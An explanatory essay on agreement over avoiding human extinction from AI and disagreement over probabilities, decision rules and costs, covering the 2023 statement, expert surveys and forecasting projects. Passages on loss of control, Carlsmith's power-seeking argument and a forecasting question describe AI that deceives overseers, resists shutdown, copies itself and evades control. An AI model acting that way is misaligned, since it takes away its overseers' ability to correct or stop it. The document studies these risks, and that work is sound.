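# Agreement on avoiding human extinction and disagreement over acceptable AI risk

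## The shared goal and the four questions it leaves open

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from AI, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers. They included the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and two researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Meta's leaders had not signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from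 Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signers.

The sentence gives no probability of extinction and no level of risk that would be too high. It doesn't mention any law, treaty or research programme, or what one would cost. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that these omissions were deliberate, because the Center wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies, and "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The Columbia Journalism Review gave a similar explanation, saying that the signers stopped at 22 words because they don't necessarily agree on what the threat looks like or how to stop it.

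An earlier letter shows what can happen when a text does name a measure. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, but few of them worked at the leading AI labs. (Lab staff had an extra reason to stay away, since a pause would have stopped their own work, so the comparison isn't clean.)

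Even the people who signed the May statement meant different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and one of AI's most outspoken critics, explained his signature to Sullivan in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* He wrote that the sentence sounds true whether you think the problem is "sorta under control" or think that advanced AI will kill everyone by default, and he called it "a tent large enough to include me". The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, but two days after the launch he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI threatened human extinction at all. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and paid little attention to the word "extinction".

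This is thin agreement, in which people share the goal of survival but not their reasons, probability estimates, limits on risk or the sacrifices they would accept. It isn't limited to people who sign statements. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Field also asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. Answers could range from "never" to "as fast as possible", and there was little consensus within or between professional groups. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, so the percentages are rough.

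### Extinction, existential catastrophe and p(doom)

Extinction means that no humans are left. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is *premature* extinction.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them.

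A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, describes it as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. The outcomes that people count as "doom" also vary, and this matters more than it might seem. Paul Christiano (2023), in *What's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?*, gave several answers to what sounds like one question. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, put these probabilities on three outcomes:

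- 20% that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete;
- 22% that AI systems which don't share human values end up governing the world;
- 46% that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years.

The outcomes overlap. The 46% is the 22% for takeover, plus 9% for mass death without a takeover, plus 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. A journalist could fairly report any of the three as Christiano's p(doom). (Christiano also asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.)

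Time spans vary as well. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. In the same article, Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", with no end date or definition of "badly", so the two figures don't show which man is more worried about extinction.

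AI could cause human extinction through misuse or loss of control. A person or group could misuse a capable system to design a biological weapon or cripple infrastructure that millions depend on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, record that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might hand over control gradually, or a system might undermine attempts to restrain it.

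The second possibility could arise from the way AI systems are trained. Developers reward behaviour and hope that the right goal results, rather than writing a goal into the system. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A far more capable system with a wrong goal and access to important computers could have reason to deceive its overseers or resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it reaching the goal. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some consider extinction a plausible result.

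### A simple test for a policy

Suppose somebody proposes a measure to reduce the danger, such as a licensing law or a pause in training larger models. A simple test is to support the measure if

p × r × L > C

where:

- p is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI without the measure;
- r is the share of that chance which the measure removes (if r is one half, a 10% chance falls to 5%);
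- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- C is the cost of the measure, in the same units as L.

The expected benefit is p × r × L, where p × r is the probability that the measure prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The examples below set L to 100 and r to one half. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A cost of 2 means a loss one fiftieth as bad as the catastrophe, which is still a very large loss.

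**Different probabilities.** Two people both want humanity to survive, count extinction as a loss of 100, and put the cost of a measure at 2. One thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so the benefit is 0.20 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, and this person supports the measure. The other thinks the chance is 0.1%, so the benefit is 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.05, a fortieth of the cost, and this person opposes it.

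They could disagree even if their estimates were much closer than that. Setting the two sides of the test equal gives p = C / (r × L), which here is 2 / 50, or 4%. This is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would support the measure and someone who puts it at 3% would oppose it, although the two might hardly notice the difference in conversation.

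One person's verdict on a measure can also depend on what counts as a "catastrophe". Christiano puts the chance that most humans die at 20% and the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 46%. Halving the first risk has a benefit of 10. Halving the second has a benefit of 23, if every outcome in that 46% counts as equally bad and the measure halves the chance of each. A measure with drawbacks of 15 would therefore fail under the first definition and pass under the second.

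**Different estimates of the drawbacks.** If both people put p at 5%, they agree on a benefit of 2.5. But one might put the measure's drawbacks at 1 and support it, while the other puts them at 5 and opposes it. They might disagree about facts, such as how many years a pause would delay new medicines, or agree on the delay but disagree about how bad it is.

Some critics of the 2023 statement pointed to costs of this sort. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology, and that more urgent harms deserve more weight. Someone can accept this and still strongly want humanity to survive. The attention that an extinction campaign draws away from present harms counts toward C.

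In the third pair, the two people use different rules. Both put p at 5% and the cost at 1, and both accept that the benefit is 2.5. The first applies the test and supports the measure. The second acts only when the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, so at 5% this person does nothing. Pointing out that the benefit is two and a half times the cost won't help, because the second person isn't comparing benefits with costs.

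Whether a limit is a more relaxed way to decide than the formula depends on the numbers. If p rises to 12% and the cost to 8, the benefit is 6. The person who follows the formula now opposes the measure, while the person with the limit supports it.

The pairs hold r fixed, but in real disputes r is at least as uncertain as p. Differences in r can produce positions that look backwards. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% but thinks a modest safety law would remove only a hundredth of it sees a benefit of 0.9, and opposes the law if its cost is 2. Someone who puts the chance at 5% but thinks the law would halve it sees a benefit of 2.5, and supports it. A person who believes, with Yudkowsky, that survival would take "a vast desperate effort" may well put r close to zero for most measures governments discuss. So opposition to a particular safety measure is weak evidence that the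 opponent thinks AI is safe.

Four questions are left open, then, when everyone has agreed that humanity should survive:

- **How likely is catastrophe?** An answer needs a stated outcome and time span, and it needs two numbers, one with the measure in place and one without.
- **By what rule should people decide?** The p × r × L test is one decision rule, meaning a procedure that turns probabilities and outcomes into a choice. A fixed limit is another, and there are rules that make no use of probabilities at all.
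- **How much risk is tolerable?** Two people who both decide by limits can still set them at 10% and at one in a million.
- **What should people give up to lower the risk?** The candidates include economic growth, better health, security and a country's lead over its rivals.

An answer to the first question doesn't determine the answers to the others. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, observe that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned estimates of roughly 10–25% in interviews while their companies went on developing AI. The executives may be lying about the number, as outsiders often conclude from this, but an executive could also believe the estimate and continue because he thinks that one company stopping would remove almost none of the risk (a tiny r), or that the benefits of AI are worth a gamble of that size. Most people would find the second belief much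 harder to accept, and p(doom) alone doesn't show which one an executive holds.

### What agreement on survival may still rule out

One reasonable reply is that a shared goal can rule out some policies even if it doesn't select any. The goal of avoiding extinction rules out deliberately replacing humanity with AI, whatever probabilities people assign to the risks. That exclusion matters, since Bengio and colleagues list the belief that less human control over AI would be desirable as a possible motive for directing a system to escape control.

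The goal may also set a minimum of effort. Schneier signed because he thought the world could surely put as much effort into AI risk as it does into future pandemics. He called this "a really low bar", but it still rules out doing nothing. The Center's own stated aims were modest. It wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Roose reports that Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. Politicians will find it harder to dismiss the subject once those names are public.

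The test shows how large this minimum is. In the first pair, halving the risk gives a benefit of 10 to the person at 20% and 0.05 to the person at 0.1%, so both will accept any measure that halves the risk and costs less than 0.05. If the doubter's probability is exactly zero, the doubter gets no benefit, and any minimum needs another basis, as it did for Schneier, who was thinking of disasters short of extinction. The cost of a simple safety test could easily fall below 0.05. The cost of a pause that delayed new medicines by several years probably would not, and the two people will disagree about any such measure that costs between 0.05 and 10.

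## How far apart the probability estimates are

Real estimates of the chance of catastrophe lie much further apart than the 20% and 0.1% in the first worked example above. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Yudkowsky above 95%, Hendrycks above 80% and Bengio at 20%. In 2021, David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the case for existential risk from AI, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, about one five-millionth of Yampolskiy's estimate.

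Lists of personal estimates are a poor way to find out what informed people think, though. They mix outcomes and time spans. Christiano's entry, for example, is the 46% he gave for the broadest of his three outcomes. Doubters also tend not to give a number, so the lists overrepresent people who are worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has said only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Surveys do somewhat better, because many people answer the same question, including some who would never have volunteered an estimate.

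### What the surveys found

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

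The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the May and June 2026 results of a larger project, which runs a standing panel of AI experts. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and another for a world in which progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

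Two older surveys still supply most of the numbers that people quote. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. One version of its main question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". (AI Impacts, a research group, repeated the survey in 2024, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.)

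The other is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting questions that resolve within a few years. They read background material, including earlier estimates, and debated each other before giving a final answer.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
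| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | No date | 5% |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
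| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight after months of access to the same material and each other's arguments. The disagreement within each group was much larger. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Some superforecasters thought the risk was negligible and others thought it was serious, so their median of 0.38% does not represent a shared view that it is small.

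### How much of the spread comes from the question

A lot of the gap between 0.38% and 25% reflects disagreement, although nobody can say what share. Some of it arises because the estimates in the table differ in the outcome, time span and conditions they cover, and in who gave them.

Summit attendees interpreted the outcome differently, so two of them could picture the same future and give very different probabilities. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment needn't make the future bad. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like today's were around to have them. The summit question also didn't mention AI, so the 25% is not quite a p(doom), although people quote it as one. Most attendees surely had AI in mind, but one said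 most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

The word "catastrophe" causes even more confusion because surveys define it differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 1% for 2030, even with rapid progress. Different thresholds explain most of the gap. The MIT survey counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic, according to the researchers' summary, *New paper*. The other panel counted only the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a much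 smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, their median was 62% by 2050.

In the Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of extinction were proportionally closer over longer time spans. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. For 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37, and for 2100 the ratio was eight.

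Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. The panel's median for 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two people accept both figures and, for simplicity, that these are the only two possibilities. If one of them gives rapid progress a 25% chance, the overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the other gives it a 75% chance, the overall risk is 8%. The second estimate is double the first, even though both people agree on how dangerous AI would be in each scenario.

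The question's wording also makes it unclear how likely the panel thought rapid progress was. The Institute originally reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but it had asked them to predict what share of the panel would later say that this scenario fitted best. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the Institute reworded the result to match the question after a critic complained.

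AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of its extinction question to random groups of respondents. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. A version that named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems, had a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the medians of random groups shouldn't have differed in this direction. Naming the cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

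The format of the answer can matter far more. The Persuasion Tournament's researchers asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages. It fell below one in ten million, a change of about a factor of a million, when they gave odds of one in some number and saw examples of very unlikely events. The examples may have had as much effect as the format. AI researchers are more used to small numbers than most people are, so this test on the public doesn't show that their answers would fall in the same way. But it does make it hard to take the difference between 3% and 5% very seriously.

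Few AI researchers mentioned existential risk when a survey asked about their worries without asking for a probability. A team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that over 4,000 took part and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of those answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, and another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human direction.

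Karanam treats this as a corrective to the extinction headlines. It is, if the headlines made anybody think that most AI researchers are deeply worried about extinction. But it doesn't conflict with a median of 5%, because the 3.4% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction and a near-certainty that it spreads misinformation, and still name misinformation as the bigger worry.

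### Who chose to answer

Surveys of people who are already worried about AI tend to produce high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and its median fell in the 40–60% band. Two years of AI progress and slightly different wording account for some of the gap, but the audience was also self-selected.

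The summit has the same problem in a milder form. People who think AI poses almost no threat to humanity rarely make a career of preventing it. Some readers of the results objected that the attendees were an even narrower group, drawn largely from one intellectual circle within AI safety, with its best-known critics missing. The 25% figure reflects what a group of committed specialists believes, and is weak evidence of what neutral experts, if there are any, would conclude.

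AI Impacts tried harder to avoid this problem but still ran into a version of it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take its survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objects that many of the questions take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that respondents analyze the risk carefully before giving a number. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

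The complaint about assumptions applies to some questions but not to the one in the table, which doesn't ask anyone to assume that such machines will exist. Both kinds of question had a median of 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives decent evidence against the broader worry that alarmed people were keener to answer. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If people with a strong interest in the topic had pushed up the overall median, this group's median should have been lower.

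Still, only about 15% of the invited researchers answered. Half of those gave 5% or more, so the survey shows only that about 7% of the researchers it contacted hold that view. Extending the result to the rest requires assuming that nonrespondents think much like respondents. This problem is worse for the London survey, whose response rate AI Impacts puts at 4%. I wouldn't rely on the exact median, but more than a thousand published AI researchers gave 5% or more, which is enough to refute the old claim that nobody in the field takes the possibility seriously.

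### September 2026

Few people outside the field had seen any of these numbers until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post had over 110 million views. Hubinger then backed Coxon in public and gave his estimate of over 10% within a decade. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under human control.

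The figure quickly made headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, which leaves out the decade. On 9 September Axios ran an explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), for readers unfamiliar with the term p(doom). Some people took Hubinger's post for a blunder and others for a marketing stunt ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Neither reading fits well with the fact that people like Hinton had been giving similar numbers for years.

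Hubinger's estimate is still high for an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median estimate of 5% for an event that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Hubinger put the chance of extinction, a far more extreme outcome, at over 10% by 2036, in less than half the time, so he is well above the middle of that panel. Newspaper readers had no way of knowing this, and later coverage didn't make comparison easier. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near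 term". Christiano gave no number this time, so it's hard to say how far his view had moved since 2023.

Axios adds that people inside a lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders heard it as a measured failure rate, like the ones engineers give for aircraft.

### Can estimates like these guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of the 2023 statement, and Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist, argued in 2024 that no one can give a trustworthy probability of extinction by AI. They went through the possible ways of estimating one and concluded that none of them works.

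One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash because it has records of millions of similar drivers. This method needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question, and there is no set of past civilisations that built superhuman AI. People do propose comparisons, such as species that humans drove extinct or earlier technologies, but the choice of comparison then determines the estimate.

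A tested theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers know roughly how many large asteroids there are and how they move, and can calculate the energy of an impact. The arguments about deception and loss of control in AI may be good, but nobody has a model that turns them into a probability and has passed tests elsewhere.

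That leaves judgement, and we normally trust a person's judgement because of their record. If a forecaster says 75% on many occasions, we can check whether the events happen about three-quarters of the time. Checking estimates of one in a thousand takes thousands of forecasts, and if a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to score it. A good record on nearer questions only partly makes up for this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly about right. This is some reason to listen to them on how fast AI will improve, but it is little evidence that they can judge whether a much more capable AI would kill people.

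The framing results strengthen this case. In the policy test from the previous section, the loss is 100 and the measure halves the risk. If the measure costs 4, the break-even risk is 4 / 50, or 8%. A government that took its p from one question in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers would use 5% and reject the measure. If it took p from the version in the same survey that mentions loss of control, it would use 10% and adopt the measure.

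Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is betting on the size of the harms and benefits, even if nobody writes down an estimate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Someone could give that answer, or the opposite one, without having thought of a percentage. In the earlier example, anyone who rejects the measure because the risk is unknowable makes the same choice as someone who puts the risk below 8%. Grace prefers the rough guesses of many informed people to the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge.

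This reply is right up to a point, but refusing to estimate p doesn't commit anyone to a particular number. Rejecting the measure implies only that p is below some ceiling, and only for people who decide by comparing expected costs and benefits. Some measures also don't need a number. If better security at AI labs pays for itself by preventing ordinary theft, it passes the test at any p, including zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of roughly this kind, which help even if the risk is negligible. Their argument is less useful for expensive measures such as a long pause, where the verdict does depend on p. Unreliable estimates are no reason to assume that p is low, since the superforecasters' 0.38% has no better record than the summit's 25%.

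## Why informed people do not converge on a probability

People often estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by breaking it into steps, such as someone building powerful AI, the AI seeking power and the safeguards failing, and then multiplying the steps' probabilities. Multiplying compounds disagreements about the individual steps. With six steps, a person who assigns 80% to each gets 0.8⁶, or 26%, while a person who assigns 35% to each gets 0.35⁶, or about 0.2%. They differ by a factor of 2.3 on each step but by a factor of more than 140 on the final estimate.

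Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known estimate of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The argument has six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what power over humans would do for those plans.
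2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
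6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the six claims probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that all the earlier claims hold. These multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%. A small increase in each probability is enough to double the product, since six equal steps of 61% give about 5% and six of 68% give about 10%.

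### When multiplying gives too low an answer

The method only works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and people find this hard. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI is hard to control and each of six steps toward disaster has a 90% chance. In the other, AI is easy to control and each step has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in would give each step 50% if asked about it separately, and multiplying those answers gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The correct probability is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%.

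The error comes from treating the steps as unrelated. If five of them have already gone wrong, this is almost certainly the dangerous world, so the sixth should get about 90% and not 50%. (Carlsmith knew that multi-step estimates can mislead, and added an appendix on the problem.)

A chain also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out deliberate misuse. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 14% chance that at least one does.

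The estimate also depends on which outcome is assumed to require a series of events. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80%, its probability is 26%. If survival requires six things to go right, each with a probability of 80%, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. Two people who reach these estimates have both done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about which outcome will happen unless something prevents it.

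### Eight weeks of argument

The Persuasion Tournament of 2022 left AI experts and superforecasters far apart, and some critics thought the participants had barely engaged with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller, much more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must represent each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

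Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

The sceptics got a reading list on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent, where the two had to summarise each other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

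The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than usual. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI rule.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
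| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap shrank from a factor of 250 to a factor of about 170, but little of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, just before the project.

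The narrow definition doesn't explain the gap either. Some sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill every human, so the researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of people within five years. The sceptics' median was 1%, and the other group's was 32%.

To test whether the two sides still misunderstood each other, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. The summaries mostly matched what the other side had said for itself. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

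One concerned participant suggested that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction and get a low probability of extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival and get a low probability of survival. If so, the two groups could have agreed on much about each step and still reached very different estimates.

Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind, so the result is not that odd. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in such projects were asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had new results from joint studies to consider, while the 22 people in the AI project mostly had each other's opinions.

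### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. They wanted questions that would be settled by 2030. Participants forecast 33 of these in about ten minutes each and spent about an hour on each of four questions, one of which ran to 2070. For every question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and what their p(doom) would be if the answer were "yes". The researchers used those two estimates and the original p(doom) to calculate what each participant's p(doom) would be if the answer were "no".

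The table gives the medians for some of these questions, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second. The researchers calculated each median separately, so the figures within a row may not be exactly consistent.

| By 2030… | Chance of yes | p(doom) if yes | p(doom) if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.10% |
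| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster's p(doom) reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 24% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 19% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

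The first question did the most to bring the groups together. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find all three abilities in leading models. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer is yes, the concerned participant rises to 30.5% and the sceptic barely moves, so the gap grows to about 30 points. If the answer is no, the concerned participant falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecast gives a 22% chance of yes, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

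The best crux that anyone found would reduce the disagreement by roughly one percentage point, or about 5%. That reduction would come from the concerned participant lowering their estimate if nothing happens, not from both participants moving toward each other.

A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will rise to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics expect little change partly because their estimates are low, so this expectation is little evidence of whether they are open-minded.

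If leading alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs at all. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, presumably because that would mean they had seen something important. Neither group trusted the other's judgement nearly as much.

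Faster US growth by 2030 and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release are both popular topics in public debate, but neither had any effect on p(doom) for the median participant in either group.

These predictions of how people would change their own forecasts are unstable, though. The concerned group estimated twice what their p(doom) would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. Their median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour. The second figure was lower than their starting estimate, perhaps because some thought that such disasters would lead to a strong response. Individual answers after an hour ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but several then lowered their estimates because of new attention from policymakers.

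### Near-agreement over a thousand years

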